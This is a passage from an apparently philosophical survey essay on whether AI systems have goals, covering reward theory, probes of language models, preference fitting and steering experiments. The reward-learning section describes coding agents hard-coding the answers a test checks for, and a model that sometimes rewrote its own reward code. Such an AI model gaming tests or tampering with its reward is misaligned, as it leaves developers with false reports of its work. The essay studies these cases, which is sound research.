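The score also measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish quickly. For a model with that goal, measuring each block once might be the right thing to do. A low score shows that a model didn't fully pursue the goal it was given, but the model may have been pursuing another one.

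### A language model in a maze

A system can also fail because it is wrong about where things are, and behaviour alone may not reveal the mistake. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at a model's internal activations as well as its moves. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, text maps of grids between 7 and 15 squares wide. The maps marked the walls, the model's position (A) and the goal (G). The model had to reach G in as few steps as possible. At each step it reasoned in words, then moved up, down, left or right.

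The system made more mistakes as the grids got larger and the walls denser. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. We would expect this of a system that was finding its way to the goal rather than relying on familiar layouts.

Sometimes a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first, which it did in every run. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Another grid had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

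Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Collecting keys may have become a goal in itself, or the model may have treated the key as a way of getting to G, since the instructions explained that keys open doors. The 75% also comes from few moves, because about 97% of the moves in the grid without a door were correct. A wrong move will also often lead towards the key by chance. As with the rat in the corridor, several goals fit what the model did.

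To find out what the model had encoded about the grid, the researchers recorded its activations just before it started to reason. They trained probes to predict from these activations what was on each square. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, correctly identified 39.1% of the squares. A nonlinear probe, a small neural network, correctly identified roughly 70%.

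The nonlinear probe's map labelled the goal square correctly in at least 83% of cases, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal and was less reliable about walls. The probe's single best guess for the goal was less than two squares from the true goal on average, even in the largest grids.

The researchers then checked the model's moves against this decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the map. The figure was 88.4% in grids with few walls and 37.4% in the most maze-like ones. They concluded that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

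This is a reasonable explanation, but the 57.9% probably overstates how much it explains. There are only four possible moves, and two are often equally good, so some mistakes will look right on an inaccurate map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the map. In the smallest grids, 97.3% of moves were right on the real grid and 90.1% on the map. The model evidently had information that the map left out, perhaps because it could still read the text of the grid while it reasoned. By the end of the model's reasoning, the probes recovered less of the grid, but another probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, up from 41.5%.

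The researchers used *activation patching* to test whether the model used the information the probes had decoded. They ran the model on two grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal, and copied activations from one run into the other. If the copied activations controlled the model's choice, the model should have moved as it did in the other grid. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once always did, but doing this for the part of the text that describes the grid is almost the same as showing the model the other grid. The study therefore doesn't show that the map the probe decoded guided the model.

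There is still good evidence that the model represents roughly where the goal is, but this doesn't show that it values being there. A model told to avoid G would also need to represent where G was, just as a rat that has been ill still connects the lever with the food. In these grids the model was always told to reach G. Researchers could reverse the instruction and keep the grid the same. Any activations that stayed the same might represent the location, and any that changed might relate to value, though they might also just represent the new instruction.

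### Whether probes have the same problem

Looking inside a system may not remove the ambiguity. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) points out that researchers have to choose the labels they train a probe on, and that different concepts can fit the same data. Researchers who looked for the board state inside a model that predicts Othello moves got very different results when they labelled the squares by colour and when they labelled them relative to the player whose turn it was. A probe trained to detect true sentences might instead detect what experts widely believe, because the two mostly coincide. One such probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones.

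The same worry applies to the grids. Every square labelled as the goal in the probe's training data contained the letter G, so the probe would have done just as well if the model had encoded only the letter's position.

Friedman and Duede also doubt that probes can distinguish mental states that play similar roles. A lawyer, for example, may act on a client's story without believing it. We find out whether someone believes a claim or merely goes along with it by seeing whether they still treat it as true when the stakes change. Friedman and Duede expect the same of desires, so even perfect access to a system's internals might not be enough to identify its desires without seeing how it chooses in different situations.

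One example comes from neuroscience. Some fish find their way in the dark with a weak electric field. Researchers had studied how these fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They learned only by watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produces signals that cover a small area. When they tested these smaller signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

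Internal evidence can distinguish systems that behaviour can't, even though Friedman and Duede are right that a probe doesn't show what it has found. If Alexander's robot and Wei Dai's behave alike in every situation, watching them won't tell them apart, but examining their programs would show that only one of them predicts the results of its actions. Two neural networks can differ in the same way, although a network is harder to read than a robot's program.

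Internal and behavioural evidence can also correct each other, because an explanation has to fit both. Suppose researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B the same grids but told it that the goal was now the square marked X and that G meant nothing. If the probe had tracked only the position of the letter G, it would still point to G while the model moved to X. If the probe pointed to X instead, the researchers would have much better reason to say that it had found a representation of the goal.

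## Does training by reward give an artificial system goals?

Engineers usually know exactly what they rewarded when they trained a system, but they may not know its goal. DeepMind rewarded AlphaGo for winning, for example, so one might infer that winning is its goal. This kind of inference works in general only under two conditions, both open to doubt: a reward must be able to express the goal, and training must make the system pursue it.

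### Goals as total reward

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. It works well for Go, where a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss expresses the goal of winning.

Engineers normally use *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the present situation and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that such rewards can't express some very simple tasks.

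Suppose a conveyor belt carries a robot back and forth between two rooms, each with a red button and a blue one. The robot presses one button per visit, and its choice doesn't affect where the belt takes it. We want it to press red in one room and blue in the other, and we don't mind which room gets which colour.

Let *a* and *b* be the rewards for pressing red and blue in the left room, and *c* and *d* the rewards for red and blue in the right room. Let *m* and *n* be the number of visits to the left and right rooms, with later visits counting for less. The belt determines *m* and *n*, so they are the same whatever the robot presses. The robot has four policies:

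| Left room | Right room | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | *ma* + *nd* |
| Blue | Red | *mb* + *nc* |
| Red | Red | *ma* + *nc* |
| Blue | Blue | *mb* + *nd* |

The totals for the two policies we want add up to *m*(*a* + *b*) + *n*(*c* + *d*), and so do the totals for the two we don't want. The two we want therefore can't both earn more than both of the others, because their sum would then be larger. If we make the two we want earn the same amount, and at least as much as each of the others, all four will tie.

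Google DeepMind (2021) gives a more natural example, in which a robot has to go all the way round a grid in either direction. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and a Markov reward can't depend on that.

These tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small artificial worlds, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, they found some that no Markov reward could express. They found more of them when the acceptable policies were less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several worlds even though no single reward works in all of them. This is awkward for the reward hypothesis, because we normally think a goal can stay the same when the surroundings change.

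One solution is to let the reward depend on the past, for example by rewarding the robot for pressing a different colour from last time. Another is to use several numbers instead of one. Miura (2023) proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that this is enough for any set of acceptable policies, apart from degenerate cases, provided the policies don't involve chance. For our robot, one number could count red presses and another blue presses, and we could accept any policy that keeps both above zero.

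### When a single reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference between possible histories, and between gambles that lead to different histories. The preference has to meet four conditions from the standard theory of utility:

- **Completeness.** For any two options, it ranks one above the other or counts them as equally good.
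- **Transitivity.** If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- **Independence.** If it ranks A above B, it still does so when there is the same chance of getting C instead of either.
- **Continuity.** If B is between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These guarantee that a utility function can express the preference, but not that we can calculate the utility of a history by adding up rewards along the way. For that, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. It allows us to write

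utility of a history = reward for its first step + γ × utility of the rest

where γ is between 0 and 1 and may depend on the first step. Suppose one future is worth 10 and another is worth 6. If the same step comes before both, and γ is 0.9, the gap between them shrinks from 4 to 3.6. An earlier step can shrink the gap or remove it, but can't reverse it. The robot's task requires a reversal, because blue is better than red in the right room if the robot has just pressed red, and worse if it has just pressed blue.

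Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can express a preference if and only if the preference meets all five of their conditions. Some apparently sensible goals don't meet them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward hypothesis leaves no room for values that we can't compare. Someone may care about both justice and mercy but be unable to rank a small gain in one against a small loss in the other, which is different from thinking them equally good.

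Goals with a fixed limit can violate independence. Suppose a self-driving taxi must save as much time as possible while using an average of at most 10 units of battery per trip. A steady route saves 5 minutes and uses 10 units. A fast route saves 9 minutes but uses 14 units, which breaks the limit, so the steady route is better. Now suppose each plan has a 50% chance of being replaced by a slow route that saves no time and uses 4 units. The steady plan now saves an average of 2.5 minutes and uses 7 units, while the fast plan saves 4.5 minutes and uses 9 units. Both are within the limit, so the fast plan is better.

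A defender of the reward hypothesis could say that the taxi company should put a price on electricity instead of setting a limit, and that the description of the robot's situation should include the last button it pressed. These are often good design choices, but they replace the original goal or description with one that suits a reward, so they don't show that the original goal already amounted to maximising reward.

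These results concern which tasks a designer can express through reward. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and uses reward to convey it to a learner, Bob. Even if Alice finds a reward that expresses her task perfectly, that does not settle what Bob will be trying to do when he has finished learning.

### What the reward leaves open

A reward can differ from what the designer wants even before training starts. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix people's ultimate goals with their beliefs about how to achieve them. A developer who wants working code might also reward a software agent for running tests, because tests usually help. An agent that learned exactly what this reward favours might run the tests far more often than is useful.

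The trained system can also pursue something other than the reward. In many common methods, only the training algorithm uses the reward, and the network being trained doesn't need any information about it. Since 2022, AI safety researchers have debated an argument based on this fact, that reward shapes a system's behavior without necessarily becoming its goal.

Suppose a program learns in mazes where the exit is always the only red object, and gets a reward for reaching it. A program that pursued rewards, exits or red things would do equally well, so we can't tell from the training which one it pursues. Similarly, natural selection favoured birds that left many descendants, but a bird can feed its chicks without any idea of descendants. Reward may differ from what matters even within an animal. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx proposes that biological reward signals are evidence about some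 further, hidden quantity.

Textbook proofs show that some learning methods eventually find the policy with the highest reward. These proofs typically assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation, which is impossible when some mistakes are fatal. A system may also avoid opportunities to increase its own reward. For example, a robot that already has the goal of keeping rooms clean has a reason not to press the button that delivers its reward, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of cleaning.

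This argument shows that a system trained by reward needn't want reward, but it doesn't rule out that the system will. The result depends partly on the method. AlphaGo searches for positions from which it is likely to win, so its search targets the outcome that DeepMind rewarded, though not the reward number itself. The result also depends on what the system has learned before it is trained by reward. The original argument relies on the system learning to pursue other things before it has any notion of reward. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. If a model already sometimes reasons about how to get a high reward, reinforcement learning can strengthen that tendency.

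### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiments on this problem, published in 2022, used a video game called CoinRun. Agents learned to run and jump past obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles well. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the skills carry over to new levels but the intended goal doesn't.

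The experiments clearly show that rewarding an agent for getting coins doesn't guarantee that it will go after them. They are weaker evidence that the agents had another goal, such as reaching the end of the level, because the agents might only have had a habit of moving right and jumping when something was in the way. As with a rat that keeps pressing a lever, we would need a test that changes the value of the outcome or blocks the usual route to tell a goal from a habit.

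Later work found that software agents built on language models sometimes write code that produces the exact answers a test checks for, instead of solving the problem. This gets them a high score in a way their developers didn't intend. It looks like the pursuit of reward, but it may not be. An agent could do this because it wants the test to pass, because it wants whatever comes with high scores, or because similar shortcuts worked during training. Even if the agent writes that it is trying to get a high reward, it may only mean that it is trying to do well.

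A more direct test would make a system choose between completing the task without reward and getting the reward without completing the task. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, then gave it a chance to change the code that calculated its reward. It did so in well under 1% of trials. This suggests that a model can learn to cheat without learning to pursue the reward signal above everything else. The result doesn't rule out a weaker interest in reward, and it applies to one older model.

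### Butlin's case that reward can produce agents

Reward doesn't determine what a system will pursue, but it may still give the system goals in another sense. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents with goals, whereas those trained by supervised learning, which provides the correct answer for each training example, are not.

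Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of action. Suppose a bird learns to peck at red pellets. Some state of its visual system indicates that a pellet is there, and the bird learns to peck when in that state because of what it indicates. For Dretske, this makes the pecking an action. Butlin objects that the theory also covers AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which learned to output "panda" when in a state that indicates pandas. AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, but it isn't pursuing anything.

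In reinforcement learning, each action affects the next situation, whereas AlexNet's answer to one picture during training had no effect on which picture came next. The feedback also doesn't identify which action would have been best. The learner therefore has to find out which actions are worth taking for what they lead to later.

Butlin illustrates this with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games in 2015. It estimates how much reward will follow from each action, with later rewards counting for less. In simplified form, it corrects each estimate using

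error = reward + γ × estimate for the best next action − current estimate

Suppose that opening a door earns nothing but leads to treasure worth 10. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the program changes each estimate by half of the error. On the first attempt, the estimate for opening the door stays at zero, but the estimate for taking the treasure rises to 5. On the second attempt, the error for opening the door is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for opening it rises to 2.25. Because the door leads to treasure, the program now ranks opening it above an action that earns 2 immediately and then nothing.

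Butlin thinks that this sensitivity to *instrumental value*, the value of an action as a means to something else, makes a system an agent if the system learned it. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best isn't generally an agent on his view, because its choices don't change the situation it will face next. A program that only plans with a model its programmer supplied isn't an agent either, because it hasn't learned.

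A system that has stopped learning can still be an agent, because the right kind of learning explains what it does. AlphaGo would therefore have had a goal during its matches, but its earliest network, which had only learned to imitate human players, would not. Similarly, a language model trained only to predict the next word isn't an agent, because its predictions during training don't affect the text it reads next. But if developers then train it by reinforcement learning on whole software tasks, each command it issues changes what it sees next, so it seems to meet Butlin's conditions.

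We could record everything AlphaGo does and use supervised learning to train another network to do the same. The least intuitive consequence of tying goals to training by reward is that only AlphaGo would have a goal, even if the copy always made the same moves. Dennett would presumably say that both want to win, since that assumption predicts the moves of both equally well.

Butlin models his view on biological functions, which depend on what natural selection preserved. In the same way, a system's history of learning can set a standard by which its behaviour succeeds or fails. He says this isn't an account of having a goal in mind or of acting from a goal rather than a habit. DQN could therefore have a goal in his sense even if everything it does is habitual in the psychologists' sense.

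This also explains why people can disagree about the CoinRun agents. By the standard set in training, the agents are supposed to get the coin, and they fail. But an observer who wants to predict their behavior should assume that they are heading for the end of the level. A system's reward history is good evidence of the standard it was trained to meet, but poor evidence of what it will do when its surroundings change.

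In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that systems using a model of the world to search ahead can reasonably count as acting for reasons. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, accepts that reinforcement learners are sensitive to instrumental value, but thinks this kind of search shows only goal-directed control. On his account, reasons have to belong to the system itself, for example because it can reflect on them and approve or reject them. The disagreement is largely about how much "acting for reasons" should require. A rat can look for food because it expects to find it, whether or not it can reflect on that expectation.

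### When an internal state evaluates something

On the representational view, a system has a goal only if it values the outcome it represents, and knowing that it was trained by reward doesn't tell us whether it does. In his 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin asks which internal states could be experiences that feel good or bad. Most of his conditions concern what a state does, and he treats consciousness as an additional requirement. We can therefore use the other conditions to ask whether a system values anything without deciding whether it feels anything.

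He suggests that such a state picks out something present or imagined, such as an action, an object or a situation, and motivates behaviour that amounts to treating it as good or bad. For example, you stop touching a bruise if touching it is bad, and you try to see a view again if it is beautiful. The state can affect your behaviour immediately or by changing what you learn to do. By contrast, if you have learned to turn left automatically at a junction, seeing the junction makes you turn, but that doesn't mean you evaluate it as good or bad.

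Butlin tentatively adds that the state should feed into further thinking instead of causing an action directly. He also considers whether it must track how good or bad the thing is. These conditions give different results for three kinds of system.

AlphaGo's value network looks like a good candidate. It evaluates possible future positions and makes the program more likely to choose moves that lead to those it rates higher. It does this during a match, without any new reward or learning.

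A network that outputs action values, such as DQN, is a weaker candidate. It produces these values at the end of its evaluation of the possible actions, and the program simply takes the action with the highest value. Butlin compares the values to feeling motivated to do something, which he distinguishes from experiencing something as good. This ranking depends on his tentative condition about further thinking. Without that condition, the difference between the two programs would be smaller, since both use estimates of future success to choose actions.

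A model that never receives its reward as input can't use that reward to evaluate anything while producing an output, because the training algorithm changes the weights only afterward. So the fact that a reward was high doesn't show that it was good for the model. Training could still produce a network that evaluates things in other ways, as AlphaGo's does. Some models also receive earlier rewards as input. In a method called *algorithm distillation*, a model can connect those rewards with its earlier observations and actions, and change what it does next.

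Butlin concludes that many evaluative states in AI systems are candidates, and that a system probably doesn't need continuing reinforcement learning to have them. He also says we need a fuller account of how a state must affect behaviour, so his verdicts are provisional. They do show that how a system uses a number is more informative than whether an engineer called it "reward" or "value".

### Whether only living things can care

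Some philosophers think that no state of an ordinary computer program could amount to caring, however the program behaves. Kiefer (2025) argues in *On the possibility of deep alignment* that genuine motivation has to come from within a system, and that this requires a particular relation between the system's thinking and its physics.

Kiefer argues that in a living thing, random physical activity is part of what drives thought and action, and the body's structure channels it. A digital computer suppresses such activity to avoid mistakes, and its program could run just as well on different hardware. He compares the computer to a sign made of flaming letters. The fire makes the message visible, but the same message could be shown without fire, and the fire could burn in any other shape.

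Kiefer's theory does not treat self-preservation as the essence of agency, unlike theories that base goals on self-maintenance. He also thinks that programming an agent to keep certain quantities stable, as a body does, wouldn't be enough to give it real desires. But the kind of life his theory requires needn't be biological. A machine could have real desires if its physical processes directly carried out its thinking, and he mentions experimental hardware that uses physical randomness to compute.

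He takes *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designer didn't intend, as a sign that artificial agents lack proper motivation. He says we should expect a sufficiently capable agent to get as much reward as it can by any available means. But this assumes that training makes reward the agent's goal. The CoinRun agents went past the coin that would have earned them a reward, and the language model in Anthropic's test rarely changed its reward code when it could have. Reward hacking also resembles taking drugs for pleasure, and we don't conclude that people who do that have no desires.

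Kiefer is right that brains and digital computers use physical variation differently, but it is harder to see why this difference determines whether something can care. After a food has made a rat ill, the rat stops pressing a lever for it because it represents the food and no longer values it. Random activity in the rat's neurons may be part of how this happens, but Kiefer needs to show that a process with the same effects and less randomness couldn't be a case of valuing.

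*Desire homuncularism* argues for a different requirement, that a system can really care about things only if it has parts that care in simpler ways. It develops a suggestion Dennett made in 2017, after he changed his mind about what minds require, and draws on the work of the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. At the lowest level, the caring would come from processes that actively keep one another going.

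The paper compares a company with a club. A company still aims to make a profit after replacing an employee, but a club's aims change when it gains or loses members, because they depend on what the members want. The paper treats a mind as more like the club, with goals that would also be harder to fake. Someone could make a company appear to have achieved its goal by changing numbers in a spreadsheet, but to do the same for a club, they would have to satisfy or deceive each member. On this view, AlphaGo has no "skin in the game", because none of its parts cares about anything.

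The comparison shows how a system can have goals that depend on its parts and are difficult to fake, but not that a system without such parts has no goals. A company that pursues profit through every change of staff is, if anything, more persistent than the club. The argument works better as an account of caring in the richer sense that success matters to the system itself. Even then, it doesn't exclude machines, since engineers could in principle build one from parts with the right organisation.

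Butlin has a more general reply to the claim that only living, self-maintaining systems have the interests that valenced experience requires. Animals have good and bad experiences connected with reproduction, which needn't help keep them alive. These experiences depend on processes inside the animal, and non-living systems can copy those processes. So the fact that a system isn't alive doesn't show that it can't value anything.

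The point about reproduction doesn't show that a nonliving thing can value anything, because every animal in the example is alive. The reply therefore depends on the claim about copying. Suppose engineers simulated a rat's brain in enough detail to control a robot body. The robot learned to press a lever for food, then stopped after the food was followed by simulated illness. Butlin would say the simulation had copied the process that matters, while Kiefer would say it had copied only the pattern, which can't care about anything without the right physics. Butlin is right on a functional view of value, because the simulated state would do everything that valuing the food does in a rat.

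## Do language models represent some outcomes as better than others?

The representational view requires some state inside the model to mark a passing test as better than a failing one. The software agent's training and the fact that it fixes the bug do not settle whether such a state exists, so researchers have started to look for such states inside language models.

### Representing the world and wanting to change it

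Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are confident that language models represent the world. They argue that the models meet the conditions set by each of the main philosophical theories of representation. One of their examples is a small model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Probes classified each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. The model also played just as well in the quarter of possible games that its training had left out, so it hadn't simply memorised games.

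Goldstein and Levinstein think it is still an open question whether language models have desires, which would require stable dispositions to act. Coding agents are striking evidence that the models do have desires. These agents break a task into parts, write code across several files, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. The agent gets its goals from a user, it starts each session with no memory of the last, and its behaviour comes from several kinds of training and instruction that may not produce a single set of priorities.

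The first two complications don't seem very serious. An employee can have the goal of doing what a manager asked, and a person with amnesia can want a cup of tea. The third matters more, but evidence from long tasks partly addresses it. The more steps a task has, the more often something will go wrong, and we would expect a patchwork of tendencies to drift off course eventually. An agent that gets back on course after dozens of failed tests probably has something that keeps it on course. This supports attributing a goal to the agent during that task, but it doesn't show that the model wants anything from one task to the next. Goldstein and Levinstein think the biggest threat comes from instability between prompts, since a slight change of wording can make a model behave very differently.

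*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) is more optimistic about views like Dennett's. Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by how accurate it is, how many situations it covers, and how easily we can derive predictions from it. "The apple wants to fall" is easy to use but covers almost nothing, because we have no independent way to say when an apple will want to fall. A language model's weights would explain its answers accurately, but nobody could use them to predict a conversation. Explanations that use beliefs and desires do reasonably well on all three counts.

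Their most original evidence comes from asking GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for the person and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who had attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, helped oversee the Reign of Terror and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have got that meaning from the training text, where nobody calls him that. According to a standard theory, people give a new name its meaning by intending it to refer to someone. If the theory is right and the name refers to Robespierre, the model had an intention.

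This is some evidence of an intention, though a short-lived one. Lederman and Mahowald also accept that the case depends on how consistent the model is. A few made-up facts don't show that a model has no beliefs, just as slips of the tongue don't show that people have no intentions, but a model that contradicted itself on every subject would have no beliefs.

### Fitting utilities to choices

One way to measure consistency is to have a model choose between many pairs of options and see whether a single utility function fits its choices. Mazeika and colleagues developed this method for language models in 2025. The usual formula treats each option's utility as varying a little from one choice to the next, around an average μ and with a spread σ:

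probability of choosing A over B = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the square root equals 1, a gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 84% and a gap of 2 gives 98%. Suppose a story, a maths problem and a table to format have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The model should then choose the story over the maths problem 84% of the time, the maths problem over the table equally often, and the story over the table 98% of the time. If the first two rates stayed the same but the model usually chose the table over the story, no utilities would fit all three results.

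The evidence is mixed on whether a utility function fits language models' preferences. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) cites two studies on this. In the first, Mazeika and colleagues found more coherent preferences in larger models. In the second, Mikaelson and colleagues found that models had some graded preferences about outcomes that concern AI systems, but that these were often not coherent.

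*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how both could be true. The researchers fitted utilities to the choices that Google's Gemma-3-27B made among thousands of tasks, from writing stories to helping with crimes. The results were quite stable under small changes. When the researchers added the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", the new utilities correlated with the old ones at 0.975. When they left out each of the five sources of tasks in turn, the correlation stayed above 0.93.

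The utilities changed much more when a prompt gave the model a different *persona* (a character that a model takes on through training or prompting). As the default assistant, Gemma liked a request for a comic story set in the TV show *Outlander* and disliked requests for help with bribery. As a mathematician, it liked a problem about colliding steel balls and disliked writing about a dog and a cat who become best friends. The correlations between the assistant's utilities and those of six other personas ranged from about 0.45 to −0.15, with an evil persona the lowest. So the model's preferences can be stable within one persona and still differ greatly between personas.

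Fitted utilities are still only attributed to the model. Like Dennett's method, they summarise what it chooses without showing that anything inside it corresponds to them.

### Telling a preference from a description

Researchers who look inside a language model for its preferences can easily find representations of emotion instead. The model needs these to keep track of the emotions in a text, whether or not it prefers anything. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, asked two models to name the emotions in Reddit comments. Inside the models, positive emotions such as joy and gratitude were grouped together, as were negative ones such as anger and disgust, much as they are in psychologists' maps of human emotion. The match with human ratings was statistically significant in 36 of 42 layers of one model and 17 of 32 in the other.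 This is good evidence that the models represent how pleasant an emotion is, but a model could do that without preferring a happy comment to an angry one.

Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a probe on choices instead of emotional words. The probe learned to predict a task's fitted utility from the model's activations just after the model had read the task. On tasks not used in training, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.95 in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. The researchers then ran three tests of whether the probe was detecting an evaluation of the task or only a description of it.

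The first was whether the probe worked on new topics. They trained it on 13 topics and tested it on a fourteenth, where it did better than a similar probe on a separate model that only encodes the meaning of text. This helps rule out the possibility that the probe merely learned which subjects the model favors.

In the second test, the researchers kept the task the same and changed what the model preferred. For instance, they told it that it hated cheese, then offered it a maths problem about cheese. Across such cases, changes in the probe's reading correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.86. The correlation was 0.88 when the prompt gave conflicting preferences, as in "You love cheese; you find math tedious", without specifying which should take priority. The researchers also changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character loved or loathed one subject. The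 task about that subject ranked first out of 50 in the probe's comparison in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

The evil persona had a larger effect. Gemma's probe normally gives harmless text a higher reading than harmful text, but under the evil persona this order reversed when the text appeared in the model's own reply. In Qwen, the gap narrowed but the order didn't reverse.

In the third test, the researchers steered Gemma as it read a pair of tasks, adding the probe's direction to its activations for one task and subtracting it for the other. Under the evil persona, the chance that Gemma would choose a given task was 6% when they steered against it and 94% when they steered towards it. Steering only one of the two tasks had a smaller effect, moving the chance from 26% to 72%. The same direction worked for every persona they tried, although they had found it using only the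 default assistant's choices.

The direction seems to represent something close to "this is worth doing", and what is worth doing depends on the persona. In free conversation, steering with it raised the evil persona's average score for evilness from 3.1 to 4.9, while the default assistant's stayed at about 1, so the direction doesn't stand for evil or for helpfulness. It also does more than make the model obey its persona prompt more closely, because the researchers could use it to make the evil persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one, which goes against that prompt.

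### What the probe leaves open

These results are strong for Gemma, but steering hardly worked in Qwen, even though Qwen's probe predicted preferences better than Gemma's. In a trial with only ten pairs of tasks, steering of a similar strength changed the probability of a choice by at most 0.06 in Qwen, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Much stronger steering changed it by at most 0.17. Gilg and colleagues suggest that this may have to do with Qwen's design, which sends each token through only some parts of the network.

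Adding the direction to Gemma's activations can change its choices, but removing it left 98% to 99% of them the same. Removing a random direction changed more of them. The most likely explanation is that Gemma's preferences are spread over many directions, so it can choose without this one.

The probe may also be less general than it seems. When the researchers trained it on one persona and tested it on another, its predictions correlated at 0.43 on average with the preferences of the tested persona, but at 0.67 with those of the persona it was trained on. It had evidently learned a good deal that was specific to the first persona. When they retrained Qwen to be a sadist, instead of prompting it, a probe trained on the assistant failed to predict the sadist's preferences (a correlation of −0.10), and a probe trained on the sadist failed to predict the assistant's (0.05).

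A further limitation is that the model was choosing between activities, not outcomes. Someone may prefer washing the dishes to drying them without caring whether the plates get clean. Similarly, a model may choose debugging over other tasks without representing working software as better than broken software. A closer test for the software agent would keep the activity the same and vary only its result.

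### "Good", "true" and "going well"

*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) also looked for a representation of goodness and found it hard to separate from truth. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported each of 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option," and found the direction along which its activations varied most. This direction accounted for 26% of the variation, and a statement's position along it correlated at 0.89 with the model's answer.

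The same direction also tracked other judgments the model made. When the model judged whether words such as "gain" and "loss" were positive or negative, the words' positions along this direction correlated at 0.96 with their positions along a direction based on those judgments alone. When it judged whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet, the corresponding correlation was 0.995. Lu and colleagues found a direction of this kind in all eight models they tested, and concluded that the models represent "what is good" and "what is true" on a shared scale.

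Steering along this axis changed the models' reasoning as well as their answers. When the researchers steered a model to accept the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary, its explanation was that "i" comes before "h".

A system with a goal has to separate what it wants from what is already the case more clearly than this. To fix a bug, for example, an agent has to represent both that the test is failing and that a pass would be better. But the study doesn't show that models confuse the two. Supporting a policy, calling a word positive and calling a statement correct are all ways of saying yes, so the shared axis may mainly represent agreement. In smaller models, the axis matched the models' own answers better than the correct ones, which fits this reading. Sentences that are true but unwelcome, such as "the test failed again", would better separate truth from goodness.

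In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a language model's estimate of whether its current approach will work. They used 300 invented conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. Once the assistant has worked out the rule, it meets the rule partway through its next paragraph. The researchers ran these conversations through Qwen3-8B and subtracted its average activations before that point from its average activations after it. For 25 new rules, the resulting direction would correctly order a pair of tokens, one from before the rule was met and one from after, at least 95% of the time.

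The direction was also useful in settings unrelated to hidden rules. On competition maths problems, the readings were higher when the model treated its answer as correct and dropped when it wrote something like "Wait" and changed course. Readings were also higher for working code than for the same code with its lines shuffled, though ordinary bugs were harder to detect. Steering towards high values made the model change course less often and write fewer comments in its code, while steering towards low values made it express more doubt and explain more.

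This is much like AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning. A low reading makes Qwen look for another approach, as we would expect a system to do in response to a bad sign, which suggests that the estimate may be more than a belief. Jiang and colleagues distinguish this kind of value from how desirable something is. After they trained copies of the model to pick one word from a list, the reading was highest on the favoured word in 36% of trials, up from 21%, but only when the word was in the model's own answer. Raising the reading on a word in the user's list didn't make the model more likely to pick it.

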